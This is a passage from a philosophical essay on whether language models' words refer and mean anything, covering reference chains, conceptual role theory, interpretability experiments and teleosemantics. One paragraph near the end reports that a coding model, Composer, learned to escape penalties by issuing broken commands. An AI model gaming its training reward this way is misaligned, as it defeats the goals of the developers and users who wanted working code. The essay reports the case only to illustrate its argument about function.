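Green thinks the looser requirement is too loose. Suppose a woman mentions Barack Obama several times and then says she had no intention of referring to anybody. She didn't intend to use the name differently, but we would start to doubt that she was referring to the former president. Green would therefore require an intention to use the name in the same way, though it may be implicit. But the example mainly raises a doubt about whether *she* referred to Obama, and Koch's claim is only about the name. Green's own Swahili case separates these, since there the word for "dog" refers to dogs although the speaker has no idea that it does. (Koch has since defended the Kripkean account in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*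 (2025).)

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that there is any chain. On Wheeler's view, training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books uses Kant's sentences in a similar way, and the fact that Kant meant something by them does not affect the count.

Wheeler still thinks a model's words refer, because of the intentions of the people who designed it. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, to which their bank sends automated messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind, because the general intentions of the programmers and staff are enough to settle which one. Likewise, a thermostat can display a truth about the temperature because its makers designed it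 to. ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers, and when it works as they intended, its names refer.

Counting is a poor comparison, because shuffling all the words in a book would not change the number of "ands", but a model trained on shuffled recipes would never learn that pancakes need milk. What a model learns depends closely on what people used their words to say. Whether this makes the model a link in a chain is a further question. Wheeler partly relies on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence, since such accounts repeat what people have published about language models. Even so, the transcript supports both sides. In one answer, ChatGPT describes its words as inheriting their reference from human sources, which is nearly Koch's view.

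Both philosophers think a model's words refer to things because of people. Wheeler agrees that an exact copy of ChatGPT that formed by accident, without training on anything people wrote, would produce no true statements. They disagree about which people matter. Suppose a designer trains a model on ordinary web text just to fill blank space in page layouts, and doesn't care whether the output is true. Wheeler's account leaves it unclear why "milk" in the output would refer to milk. On Koch's account it would, because the recipes are still in the training text. Koch's answer seems more plausible, because if the filler included the sentence "Pancakes usually contain milk", a reader who called it true would surely be right.

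### Second-hand reference

If a model's words refer to things only because of other people, their reference seems to be merely derived. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, where they argue that models get around the symbol grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded.

They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of propositions. Let h be the person's situation, meaning what she knows and wants to find out. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally placed person could draw from reliable human writing, and P_AI(h) is the set that a user reads off from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

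P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and anything in the first set but not in the second is a hallucination. Different situations can lead to the same prompt, in which case the only safe answers are those that belong to P_human for all of them. For example, suppose one cook has a recipe with cow's milk and another has a recipe with oat milk, and both type "flour, eggs, salt". "You need some kind of milk" is safe for both cooks, and "You need cow's milk" is not.

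In their diagram, people also have an arrow for experience that runs directly to the world, and the model doesn't. But Luke has no experience of Peano either. His word refers thanks to other people too, and nobody concludes that it refers only from an interpreter's point of view. Luke does have plenty of experience of other things, and perhaps a language would refer to nothing if none of its users had any experience. It doesn't follow that each user needs experience for each word to refer. The framework couldn't show that they do anyway, because it assumes that a human user assigns propositions to the model's output.

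So the contrast between original and derived aboutness does not distinguish Luke's use of "Peano" from the model's. Any difference between Luke and the model more likely lies in what he was doing when he sent the message.

### How many words have a chain?

Chains of use explain reference best for names and for natural kinds such as water. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, ask what "democracy" would trace back to, since nobody ever pointed at democracy and named it. They also ask what "here" and "us" could refer to in a model's output. If a chatbot prints "We're out of milk here", there is no kitchen for "here" to refer to. Green similarly objects that Koch does not deal with words like "every", "might" and "not".

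This is a good objection to any claim that inheritance explains the meaning of everything a model writes. In "You need milk, not water", inheritance explains only two of the five words. The objection suggests that the meaning of the model's "not" needs a different explanation, but it gives no reason to think the word is meaningless. Green's own explanation, which relies on a model's sensitivity to grammar, covers all words equally.

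Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer another explanation, which covers more than names. They defend the idea that models resemble photocopiers and printing presses, which pass on content without creating any. Even a sentence that nobody has written before may be meaningful in this derivative way. As Mandelkern and Linzen describe the view, models are not members of our speech community, but their words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible. The view has difficulty explaining names that a model invents.

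Baggio and Murphy also object that only people refer, by using words, and that words themselves never do. On their view, the ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same data and differ only in what the reader supposes about the sender. Yet they also want people to be able to check a model's biography of Peano for mistakes, and they admit that we could not call its false statements false if its "Peano" referred to nobody. That is a strong reason to accept that the word refers, whatever we decide about the model.

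Søgaard objects on different grounds, that inheritance is too easy. Suppose two models train on the same text, in which the only sentence about slamming doors is "Benny slams the door". Both learn to predict "door", but one relies on the word "slams" and the other on the name "Benny". The first seems to have learned something about slamming that the second has not, even though their words have the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this because they make no claim about what a model understands, but finding that out requires looking at what the model has learned.

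### Concepts and their neighbours

Piantadosi and Hill reject Bender and Koller's assumption that a system without reference has no meaning. "Aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine" are both meaningful, although no such accordion exists and no such machine could exist. Even for ordinary objects, reference seems secondary. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them bigger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. We would recognise all of these as stamps because, roughly speaking, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards were introduced, nobody had to learn a new meaning for "stamp" to know that a card could pay for one.

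On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. The theory can explain the words that chains of use leave out. For example, "and" means what it does because of how it combines with "true" and "false", so it doesn't need to stand for an object.

The octopus, then, knows part of what "coconut" means. He doesn't know what coconuts look like, but he may know that people eat them and can fire them from catapults. Piantadosi and Hill compare him to people who did not yet know that water is H₂O. Their concept of water already had meaning, and it became richer when they found out. A model's meanings could grow in a similar way when developers add images or other kinds of experience.

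If they are right, we have to examine how a system's inner states relate to one another to tell whether it has meanings. Knowing that it trained on text or that its task was prediction isn't enough. This is an advantage over Bender and Koller's argument, which was meant to settle the matter without examining the system.

But the same relations between words may fit more than one thing. On Earth and Twin Earth, "water" has the same relations to "drink", "river" and "wet", yet it refers to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference is part of the role of some concepts, but relations between words don't explain how those concepts come to refer.

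Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, tries to combine roles with chains. A chain of use explains how "Paris" became connected with a city, but not how anyone settles on Paris, France in one sentence and Paris, Texas in another. Rhee thinks a speaker needs a *referential profile* to do that, a structured set of abilities to tell the thing from others, draw inferences about it, accept corrections and keep talking about it. Two people may have quite different images of Paris, and neither can inspect the other's, so they judge whether they are talking about the same city by how the conversation goes. Rhee suggests that people's conversations leave traces of these profiles in text, and that training can turn the traces into numerical structure inside a model. Any reference the model has would be derivative, but it would also guide what the model does next.

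### Looking inside

A model might produce the right words without keeping track of anything they describe. To check, researchers use a classifier, called a *probe*, to read from the model's internal activity some fact about what the words describe. They then *intervene* by changing that activity to what it would be if the fact were different, and see whether the output changes to match.

The classic experiment uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, with the same general design as GPT, to predict the next move in written lists of moves. They gave it neither a board nor the rules, but nearly all its predictions were legal moves. They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty,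 black or white. The best probes were wrong less than 2% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for probes of an untrained network.

They then altered the activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board. It could not have memorised moves for an impossible position, so it must have been using something like a board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" more directly than as black and white.

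Othello is much simpler than the world, and a list of moves is a complete record of a game, whereas a recipe leaves out nearly everything about the kitchen. A network can also predict well without an accurate inner model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a network they trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. It nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by its output included streets that don't exist, and it handled detours badly.

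Models trained on ordinary text provide similar evidence. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which the relations between a model's colour words were much the same as those between the colours themselves. In another, models needed only a few examples linking words to the things they describe to match the rest. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed Meta's Llama 2 and could read off the approximate latitude and longitude of places mentioned in its training text. These results mostly show that the information is present, and are weaker evidence that the models rely on it.

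Søgaard reports that the arrangement of words inside models is similar across languages. If "milk" is near "cow" and far from "gravel" in an English model, "lait" will have matching neighbours in a French one. Researchers have used these similarities to extract bilingual dictionaries without any translated examples, which would be impossible if the models had learned only which word forms go together. The arrangement in text models also resembles the one in models that learn from images. This suggests that a system given a lot of English text and a lot of unlabelled photographs could make at least some connections between them, though Bender and Koller, who imagined such a system, thought it had no way to do so.

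The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that similarity of structure is trivial, because given enough objects, one can always find *some* relation among them that mirrors a given structure. Søgaard replies that the relations in these comparisons are fixed in advance, so the match could have failed. Søgaard also adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's condition that a match gives inner states content only if it helps explain why the system succeeds at its task.

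The best evidence that language models use internal representations of concepts comes from experiments that alter those representations. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas, meaning patterns of activity associated with that topic, became active before the model answered "Austin", although the prompt did not mention Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active in all three. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the word for "cold" in each language.

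This is roughly what we would expect from conceptual role theory. The state for Texas has a place in a network of relations, and replacing it with a different state changes the answer to match. But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model had also been through preference training, so we can't attribute all of this to predicting text.

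In 2026 Rhee drew on further results of this kind, including features for particular entities, neurons linked to particular facts, and directions in a model's activity associated with emotions. Rhee regards them as indirect evidence for referential profiles but denies that they show human reference. That seems right. A feature for a bridge or a city may perform many of the functions of a profile, but the experiments identify it by its effects on text, whereas a person who refers to a city can also travel there.

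Structure alone does not settle what the Othello network's states represent. If people somewhere played a game with coins on a muffin tray, and its legal moves happened to correspond exactly to those of Othello, nothing inside the network would make its states represent Othello boards rather than muffin trays. The obvious reason to say "Othello" is that the network was trained on records of Othello games, which is a fact about its history. Søgaard combines the structural and historical approaches for a similar reason, suggesting that structure does more to fix the content of colour concepts, while chains of use do more for names. Training might also fix content by selecting states for tracking one thing rather than another.

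### From content to speaker

Inheritance is relevant to linguistic meaning because it can explain why the word "milk" on the cook's screen refers to milk. The experiments on inner structure can show that a state inside the model represents Texas or a black disc, which is a matter of mental content. Piantadosi and Hill go further and argue that a model's output has "semantic intent" because it arises from an inner representation of what the words mean. They also think models probably plan, implicitly, what their sentences will achieve.

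There is now some evidence that language models can plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write rhyming couplets, and found that features for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", became active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This suggests that the model selects a rhyme word in advance and writes the line to end with it.

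But choosing a word in advance is different from trying to tell somebody something. A poet practising alone can plan every rhyme without addressing anyone. Semantic intent, as Piantadosi and Hill define it, requires even less, only that words come from an inner state with the right content. People who talk in their sleep may meet this requirement. Piantadosi and Hill themselves list knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words among the things that models still lack.

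When Izzy types "Get me out of here!", he is asking somebody to open the chamber. A language model can print the same sentence with the same conventional meaning. The model might also have inner states that represent chambers, doors and being let out, but we would still not know whether it was asking for anything.

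## Whether training can give a model's states a function of their own

The obvious reason to say that the Othello network's states represent Othello boards, and not muffin trays, is the network's history. Teleosemantics makes this kind of reason into a theory. It holds that a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about or to guide behaviour towards. If training can do for a language model roughly what evolution did for animals, the model may have states that are about milk, and that can be wrong about milk, even if it never wants any. This is the selected-function reading of "serves". The main dispute about it is whether a function can be the model's own when someone else benefits.

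### The frog and the fly

When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, certain nerve cells in the frog's eye fire and the frog shoots out its tongue. Some ancestral frogs had cells that fired reliably at flies, while others had cells that fired at shadows or not at all. The first group ate better and left more offspring, and today's frogs inherited cells like theirs.

Most teleosemantic theories take a part's function to be the effect that explains why parts of that kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because only pumping kept animals alive. Frogs have cells that tend to fire when flies are present, and they still have them because this firing helped frogs catch flies. On the simplest version of the theory, the firing therefore has the function of carrying information about flies, and it represents a fly.

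This explains how the frog can make a mistake, which information alone cannot explain. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although nobody thinks they have content. A tree that grows two rings in one year hasn't made a mistake, though someone who counts the rings may make one. If the frog's cells represented whatever made them fire, a frog that snapped at an air-gun pellet would be right about it. But pellets never fed any frogs, so they don't explain why frogs have these cells. When a pellet makes the cells fire, they fail at their function, as a heart does when it stops pumping.

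This is a mistake even if the frog doesn't want a fly and nobody interprets what its cells are doing. Frogs made such mistakes long before there were biologists to study them. The theory therefore promises to explain original aboutness using nothing more mysterious than natural selection. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* dates the theory to the mid-1980s, when Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published the groundbreaking works.

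### What a signal tracks and what its user needs

In the ponds where frogs evolved, flies were food and were also small, dark and moving, so it is unclear whether the frog's cells represent flies, food, or small dark moving things.

Some philosophers explain what the signal represents by what it carries information about. Fred Dretske held that a state comes to represent something when learning gives the state control over a movement because it indicates that thing. Karen Neander argued that evolution selected the frog's cells to respond to small, dark, moving things. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly but gets no food from it. The cells would be in error if they fired when nothing was there.

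Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the signal, its "consumer". The frog's tongue and stomach can do their jobs only if there is food in front of the frog, so the firing represents food, and firing at a pellet is an error. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies the same idea to monkeys that run up trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The first call is about leopards because running up a tree is a good response to a leopard, and the other two are about eagles and snakes for similar reasons.

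Millikan's version comes closest to the argument from needs, because what a state represents depends on what its user needs to succeed. But it supports premise 1 less than it seems to, because premise 1 requires a word to serve the speaker's needs, and the user may be someone else. The user of an alarm call, for example, is the monkey that hears it. A monkey that is already safe in a tree may get nothing from calling, but its call is still about a leopard because of what the listeners do. Also, a user "needs" whatever it requires to perform its function, and that function may not be keeping anything alive.

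In the pancake exchange, the listener is the cook. But inside the model, some layers produce a pattern of activity and later layers use it to choose the next token, so both the producer and the consumer of a state are parts of the model. What the later layers need depends on what training selected them to do.

### Five kinds of grounding and two conditions

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training can select a model's states for carrying information about the world. The title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. The paper appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, after several years of revision.

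Coelho Mollo and Millière begin by separating five things that people call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "milk" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Milk itself |
| Sensorimotor | Inner representations of how milk looks and tastes, or of pouring it |
| Relational | Other words, such as "cow" and "drink" |
| Communicative | What the other person in the conversation takes "milk" to mean |
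| Epistemic | Stored information about milk, for instance in a database |

They think only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. The other kinds connect representations only to other representations, which still have to be connected to the world. (They make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other words.) They classify Harnad's solution as sensorimotor grounding and reject it on the same grounds. This is a little unfair to Harnad, whose horse detectors respond to horses and not just to other symbols. But a detector can respond to horses without there being anything it is supposed to get right, and a theory of content also has to explain what makes a representation right or wrong.

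On their account, a state is referentially grounded if it carries information about something in the world, the system uses that information, and a history of selection gave the state the function of carrying it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think models can easily meet the informational condition. A model has had no contact with milk, but the people who wrote its training text have. Most people's information about enriched uranium is just as indirect. The form of a text even reflects some of the world's structure. For example, people tend to recount events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici".

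The selection condition is harder to meet, because success at predicting text depends only on words. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions it may perform by doing so, such as describing the world accurately.

Their main argument is about fine-tuning. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Asked what liquid goes into pancakes, the model sometimes answers "milk" and sometimes "vinegar". Training makes "milk" more probable by strengthening patterns of activity that carry information about what pancakes contain. Those patterns then have the function of tracking the ingredients, and they fail at it when they lead the model to get a recipe wrong. A model whose states have this function can still make things up occasionally, just as a frog can still sometimes snap at a pellet.

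Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about training on prediction alone. They think it favours states that track the facts behind the text, because tracking a fact is more efficient than memorising the many ways people express it. Their best example is the Othello network, but they suspect the argument works only in limited domains like board games, where strict rules connect the text to what it records.

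Their theory has a strange consequence, which they accept. Suppose engineers set a new network's weights at random and, by chance, get exactly the weights of a trained chatbot. The two networks would respond identically to every question, but only the trained one's states would represent anything, because the other has no history to determine what counts as success. (Philosophers have long argued about a similar case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a man.) If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, nobody could tell whether a model's states have content just by examining its behaviour and inner workings. People who find this hard to believe have a reason to doubt teleosemantics in general, including what it implies about frogs.

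### Cameras, bodies and agents

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model doesn't need a camera or a body to represent milk, and that having either isn't enough. They doubt that the states of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, represent the world, because the only standard of success in its training was a correct match. They also discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction down into steps for a robot to carry out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body doesn't affect what the model's states represent.

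Their view of SayCan follows from their theory, but their doubt about CLIP is hard to reconcile with their argument about prediction. If learning to predict Othello moves can select for states that track the board, then learning to match photographs with captions should be able to select for states that track milk, since many of the correct matches have milk in common. Their objection that nothing selects CLIP's states for tracking more than the matching task requires applies equally to the Othello network, because nothing selected its states for tracking more than prediction required.

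Looking back on the paper in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the most interesting cases to be robots whose training links perception, action and success, such as those running on Google's Gemini Robotics models. A state in one of these models might persist because it helped a robot take a carton of milk out of a fridge without crushing it. This should satisfy a critic who thinks meaning requires contact with the world, but not one who thinks it requires having needs, since the robot has no use for the milk.

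They also ask what has the content in an agent that combines a language model with stored notes, search and other software. It could be the model, the temporary state of the whole system, a part that makes plans, or a series of actions over time. Different parts might get their contents from different histories. If a model's states do have content, that content may not match any human concept. Researchers might label a state "milk" when it tracks a mixture of ingredients, phrasings and readers' tastes that happened to affect reward.

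### Milk, beliefs or text

The frog's cells respond to a pattern of light, but the response gets the frog fed only when a fly causes the pattern. This gives a teleosemanticist a reason to say that the cells represent the fly. Pre-training gives no similar reason to look beyond the text, because a model that predicts the right token has succeeded completely, whether or not the text is true.

Mallory's conclusion in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* fits this contrast. The paper analyses an algorithm for producing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. In a talk on the same work, Mallory focused on Word2Vec, an early method that trains a small network to predict missing words. Mallory uses Millikan's consumer-based approach and argues that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's name for states that describe and direct at the same time.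 A bee's dance, for example, both indicates where nectar is and sends other bees to it. According to Mallory, an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. The embedding for "milk" might represent a fact about the word, namely that it often appears near "cow".

So under the version of teleosemantics closest to the argument from needs, the states of a system that needs nothing can have content, though that content is about text. This doesn't settle what a chatbot's states represent, because chatbots, unlike Word2Vec, are fine-tuned.

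*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a pre-trained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. Suppose every rater believes the popular myth that drinking milk makes the body produce more phlegm. The raters will prefer answers that repeat the myth, and training will strengthen whatever states lead to those answers. The model will then have succeeded by the only standard the training used. Coelho Mollo and Millière's judges, who always prefer the more accurate answer, are idealised, because real judges can only prefer what they believe is accurate.

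However, most of what raters believe about pancakes is true and comes from their experience with pancakes. A state that tracks their beliefs therefore also tracks the facts, and it is unclear which it represents, much as it is unclear whether the frog's cells represent flies or small dark things.

The objection is also weaker against task training. When a model's code is run, it works or fails regardless of what anyone believes. A state that tracks which files exist could persist because it tracks them correctly. Files are part of the world, but this kind of training does less to explain how a state could be about milk, since few automatic checks depend on facts about milk.

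Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also denies that language models represent the world directly, but on different grounds. Ruyant draws on accounts of representation from the philosophy of science and concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate text, which the model's makers construct. People mostly use the model to generate fictitious members of that class. "You need milk" would then be an invented example of a good answer, though it can have real effects once the cook takes it as advice.

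Ruyant may be right about what a language model as a whole represents, but that doesn't settle what the states inside it represent. A novelist who writes a convincing letter from a baker has invented an example of a letter, but she still has to keep track of what goes into bread.

### Whose benefit counts

Suppose a state in a chatbot does track milk. The people who benefit are the cook, who gets good pancakes, and the company that sells the chatbot. Cojocariu, a philosophy student at the University of Bucharest, argues that the state's connection to the world is therefore borrowed. A frog whose cells misfire goes hungry, so the animal whose states have content is also the one that suffers if they are wrong. Cojocariu grants that training is real selection, but argues that preference training selects only for satisfying the raters, who are the ones who have had contact with milk. Cojocariu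 concludes that teleosemantics applies only where selection involves contact with the world.

This objection conflates two complaints. One is that training selects for pleasing text and not for tracking the world, and the other is that someone other than the model benefits. Established philosophers have mostly pressed the first. Patrick Butlin, for instance, argued in 2021 that predicting words is a task about language and so could not make a model's outputs meaningful, though he has since modified his view. The complaint about benefit matters most to the argument from needs.

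Cojocariu contrasts a model's training with a child learning "hot" from a burn. But many children learn "hot" from a parent's warning, and Bruner's boy with the picture book learned from his mother approving the words he said. Her approval relied on her own experience, as a rater's does. If learning from someone else's standards disqualifies a model, it should also disqualify much of what the boy learned. Cojocariu can reply that a child has usually met cats before she learns the word "cat". This difference is real, but it concerns the learner's experience, not who benefits from the learning.

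Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars, where it goes on suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Its associations would change only after someone trained it on text the settlers had written. The example does show that a model's training can leave it out of date. But a frog in a laboratory full of pellets goes on snapping too, and teleosemanticists treat this as a standard case of *misrepresentation*, which requires content. (A current chatbot would probably also stop recommending fresh air if the settlers told it where they were.)

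The most direct reply to the complaint about benefit is that artificial selection is still selection. Breeders developed the Lagotto Romagnolo, an Italian dog, to find truffles for people to eat. The state in the dog's brain that tracks truffles is surely about truffles, and it is wrong if someone has buried a rag soaked in truffle oil. The state's content doesn't belong to people just because they get the truffles.

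A critic could object that the dogs did benefit, since breeders let the best truffle-finders have more puppies. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their 2026 reflections that such a benefit matters, because they require that carrying the information "helped the system's persistence and/or reproduction". But by that measure a popular chatbot also benefits, since the company runs more copies of it. A critic who denies that this benefits the chatbot has to explain why having more puppies benefits a dog. The reason may be that a dog has a life that can go well or badly, but selection doesn't explain that.

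On Nicholas Shea's account, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also draw on, learning from feedback is enough to give a state a function, even without reproduction. Someone who practises darts may develop states that track her distance from the board, and these states persist because throws that rely on them tend to hit. This holds even if hitting the board never helped her survive. A critic can reply that a hit counts as success only because she wants to hit the board, whereas developers decide what counts as success for a model. But if so, her wants give the states their function, and the critic is relying on present motives instead of selection.

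If learning is enough to give a state a function, though, even a thermostat's states may qualify. In an ordinary thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms up and switches off the heater. The strip has a function because engineers chose it for doing this. It can go wrong if sunlight falls on it, but that counts as an error only because of what the engineers wanted it to do. Lambert's thermostat learns from rewards when to switch the heater on. On Shea's account, a state that tracks the cold could get its function from that learning, even if no engineer had thought of that state. A reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's reflections made a similar comparison with industrial controllers, which people also tune until they work.

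Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding anything about edges, and they claim no more than this for language models. Many people would find it absurd to say that a few hours of trial and error can give a thermostat states that are about the cold, but it seems less absurd if being about something doesn't require understanding it.

Training can give a state inside a model a function that nobody intended and that doesn't benefit the model. Composer, Cursor's coding model, learned to escape penalties by issuing broken commands. Suppose one of its states tracked how likely the model was to fail and triggered those commands. Judged by its history, that would be the state's function, and the state would be performing it well. The function wouldn't come from Cursor's engineers or users, who all wanted working code. But it wouldn't meet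 a need of the model's either, since the model doesn't need rewards.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a model's parts get their functions from what people design and use the model for, rather than from its training. On this view, a part can have a function even if nobody knows the part exists. Roman concrete lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted durable concrete, so forming plates was the minerals' function. By this standard, the state that triggered Composer's broken commands was malfunctioning.

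One argument for this proposal is that researchers who look inside models usually want to know why a model succeeds or fails at the tasks people use it for now, regardless of what training favoured. This is a good reason for them to define function by current use. But if a state's content depends on people's purposes, its aboutness is derived, as the critic claimed.

A critic who relies on training history has a different problem, which depends on what counts as serving the system. If any selected function counts, premise 2 is probably false of many current models. If only functions that benefit the system count, premise 2 is easier to defend, but teleosemantics gives premise 1 little support, since a state can have a function, and so be right or wrong, without benefiting the system it is in. The online essay *Teleosemantics!* gives a short version of the theory that leaves out benefit, in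 which a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately.

### The function of a public word

Teleosemantics can also apply to words themselves. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that a model's inner states have content but argues that its words are meaningful anyway. Grindrod notes that a model could learn to predict text in an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing, so prediction alone doesn't seem to give its states functions that involve the world. Grindrod also thinks it would be odd if fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", determined whether its states have content.

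Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content depends little on how impressive the system is. Simple animals have states with content, and a brief period of training could supply a standard of success that was missing before. This seems right, and fine-tuning has become less marginal since Grindrod wrote, because developers now put a lot of effort into training models on tasks.

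Grindrod's positive argument uses Millikan's account of language. Millikan holds that words survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers, and she calls this their stabilizing function. People keep saying "milk", and others keep responding in the usual way, because enough of them get what they want by doing so. Sentences that state facts survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. A particular sentence has this function even when it fails to perform it, for example because nobody believes it.

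On this account, a new use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps explain why that use occurs. Ants that trace "milk" in the sand do so by chance, so the word's function doesn't help explain the trail. A language model trains on a vast record of people using "milk" for their purposes, and Grindrod thinks it becomes sensitive to the factors that led them to use the word. The model prints "milk" for the cook partly because the word has worked for people before. Grindrod acknowledges that this happens in a "particular, non-human way".

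It is harder to say how much sensitivity is enough. Grindrod denies that the same applies to a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it. But even a bigram model prints "milk" after "oat" because people have found it useful to say "oat milk". The two models may differ only in degree, in which case the meaningfulness of their words would seem to come in degrees too. It might be better to say that both models print meaningful words and that only the larger one is good at choosing them.

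On Millikan's account, linguistic meaning depends partly on needs, since people would have stopped saying "milk" if the word had never helped them get anything. But the account doesn't require every speaker to benefit. A waiter who dislikes milk still uses the word meaningfully when he asks a customer whether she wants some in her coffee.

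## Whether meaning something requires wants of one's own

The waiter also means something by his question. He has no use for the milk, but he wants the customer to tell him whether to bring it. On the present-motive reading of the argument from needs, a language model has no such aim. It may print "milk" in the right place, but it isn't trying to get anything by doing so. To assess this reading, we have to know what sort of motive speaker meaning requires. Needing milk, wanting milk and intending to ask about milk are different things, and a model might have one without the others.

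### What Grice requires

Most philosophers who discuss speaker meaning start from Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning". Grice set aside the sense in which smoke means fire and asked what it takes for a person to mean something by an utterance. Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, gives a standard version of his answer. A speaker means m by an utterance if and only if she intends that

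1. her audience come to believe m,
2. they recognise that she intends this, and
3. they believe m because they recognise it.

Suppose a woman wants her husband to know that they are out of milk. If she leaves the empty carton on the table, he will find out from the carton, whether or not he realises she left it there for him. If she tells him, he believes it because he sees that she intends him to. On Grice's account, she means that they are out of milk when she tells him, but not when she leaves the carton.

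For a request, the intended effect is an action instead of a belief. The toddler who says "milk" intends her father to fetch some, and to do it because he understands what she is after. (Toddlers may not have intentions as complex as that, as the leaner readings of the repair experiments suggest.)

These conditions don't require the speaker to need anything, or to benefit if her audience believes her. She has to want something, but only in the thin sense in which anyone who does something on purpose wants to do it. Grice's analysis therefore supports a weaker claim than premise 1, namely that a speaker means something only if she has an aim that concerns her audience.

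Grice also hoped to explain linguistic meaning in terms of speaker meaning. Later philosophers took this idea further, as Stone and Stojnić (2026) describe in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. David Kaplan, for example, held that a speaker's intention determines even which word she has used. On his view, a speaker who says "racket" has used the word for a noise if that is the word she meant to repeat. If he is right, a system without intentions may not even produce words.

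### Five uses of a word

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) approach the subject as psychologists and list five things that understanding words should enable a speaker to do. They don't claim the list is complete, but they think a system that cannot do all five falls far short of understanding words as people do.

| What a grasp of words should support | Lake and Murphy's example | Current models |
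|---|---|---|
| Describing what one sees | "That knife is in the wrong place" | Chatbots that accept images do this well |
| Choosing words from one's own desires, goals or plans | "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter" | Philosophers and scientists disagree |
| Responding to instructions | "Pick up the knife carefully" | Routine on a computer, less reliable for robots |
| Making and understanding new combinations | "Apartment dog" | Routine |
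| Changing one's beliefs because of what someone says | "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals" | Within a conversation; afterwards, only through stored notes or further training |

When Lake and Murphy wrote, models did poorly at all of this, making mistakes that current models no longer make. An image-captioning system described a blue car with its hood open as having a suitcase on top. Another system could recognise ordinary umbrellas, but when shown animals sheltering under leaves and flowers, it typically ranked "umbrella" about 180th out of 1,000 labels. GPT-2 was little better with words alone. People know that empty stores lose money, although losing money is not typical of stores or of empty things. GPT-2 got only 7 of 15 such combinations right. When told to pick up a knife, it continued with advice to put the knife in your pocket.

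People still dispute whether language models choose words out of desires of their own, because the answer depends on where the words come from. Anyone can check whether a model has described a photograph correctly. But if a woman who needs to cut some butter and an actress playing her both say "I am looking for a knife", we can't tell from the sentence alone which of them wants one.

Lake and Murphy favour an account of speech in which the speaker starts with a thought she wishes to communicate and then finds words for its parts. They found nothing like this in the dialogue systems of the time. Systems that booked flights had goals, but they could discuss only flights and mostly produced canned sentences. Systems that could chat about anything merely reacted to what the user had just typed. Today's agents write fluently about almost anything and also work towards a result.

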